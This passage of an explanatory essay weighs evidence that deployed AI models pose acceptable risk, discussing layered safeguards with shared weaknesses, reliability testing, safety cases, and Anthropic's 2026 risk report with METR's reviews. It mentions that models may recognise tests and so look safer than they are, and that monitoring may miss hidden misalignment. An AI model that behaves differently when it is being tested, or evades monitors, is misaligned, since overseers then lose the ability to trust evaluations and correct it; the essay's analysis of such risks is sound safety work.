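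The record may also come from systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. A thousand harmless mistakes by such a system are weak evidence about a successor that can plan for days and break into networks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are not yet settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

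This is a strong case against relying on repairs alone. It holds even if the number of failures is finite, because one catastrophic fault would be enough.

### What can support a claim of acceptable risk

Besides repairing a model, developers can withdraw it after a year, which limits its expected failures regardless of how the curve would have continued. They can also keep it away from systems where a failure would be catastrophic. But a replacement will usually take over the work, so withdrawing one model limits the risk from AI as a whole only if the next one is at least as safe. Limits on access can also fail, as the accidental internet connections in Anthropic's tests showed.

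Layers of protection can reduce the chance that one failure becomes a disaster. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses a tenth of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 1 dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If 2 percent of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 program versions is a reason to expect shared weaknesses, particularly when a developer uses similar AI models to do the work and to monitor it.

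Direct testing can provide much of the evidence about failures that are serious but not catastrophic. Zhao gives the example of a company that accepts a customer-support model only if it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of billing disputes end in a serious failure. To reach that confidence, the company needs 119 independent conversations without a serious failure. Conversations that share customers or documents contain less information, so it would need more of them. If the limit were one failure in a billion conversations, the company would have to rely on evidence other than testing, as is done for aircraft. Zhao also stresses that reliability claims complement separate arguments for safety and security and can't replace them.

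The usual way to combine such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt at one for deployed AI models. It concluded that the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible", and did not claim that the models would never misbehave.

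Anthropic's August 2026 report extends this approach and rates the risk one step higher, as low. Its main argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. It considers prevention likely for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular situations.

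None of this depends on how many failures a model would have if it ran for ever. The weak point is that the claims may all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, tests for hidden abilities and misalignment could both make the models look safer than they are, and multiplying the claims' separate chances of being wrong would understate the risk.

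METR assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

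The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions did not change. The agreement that risk is low is therefore useful evidence, but it is an expert judgement about particular models, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion more than Anthropic's argument for it.

In November, METR examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A safety case that depends on models having limited abilities can therefore weaken with each new model, even if developers fix every failure they find.
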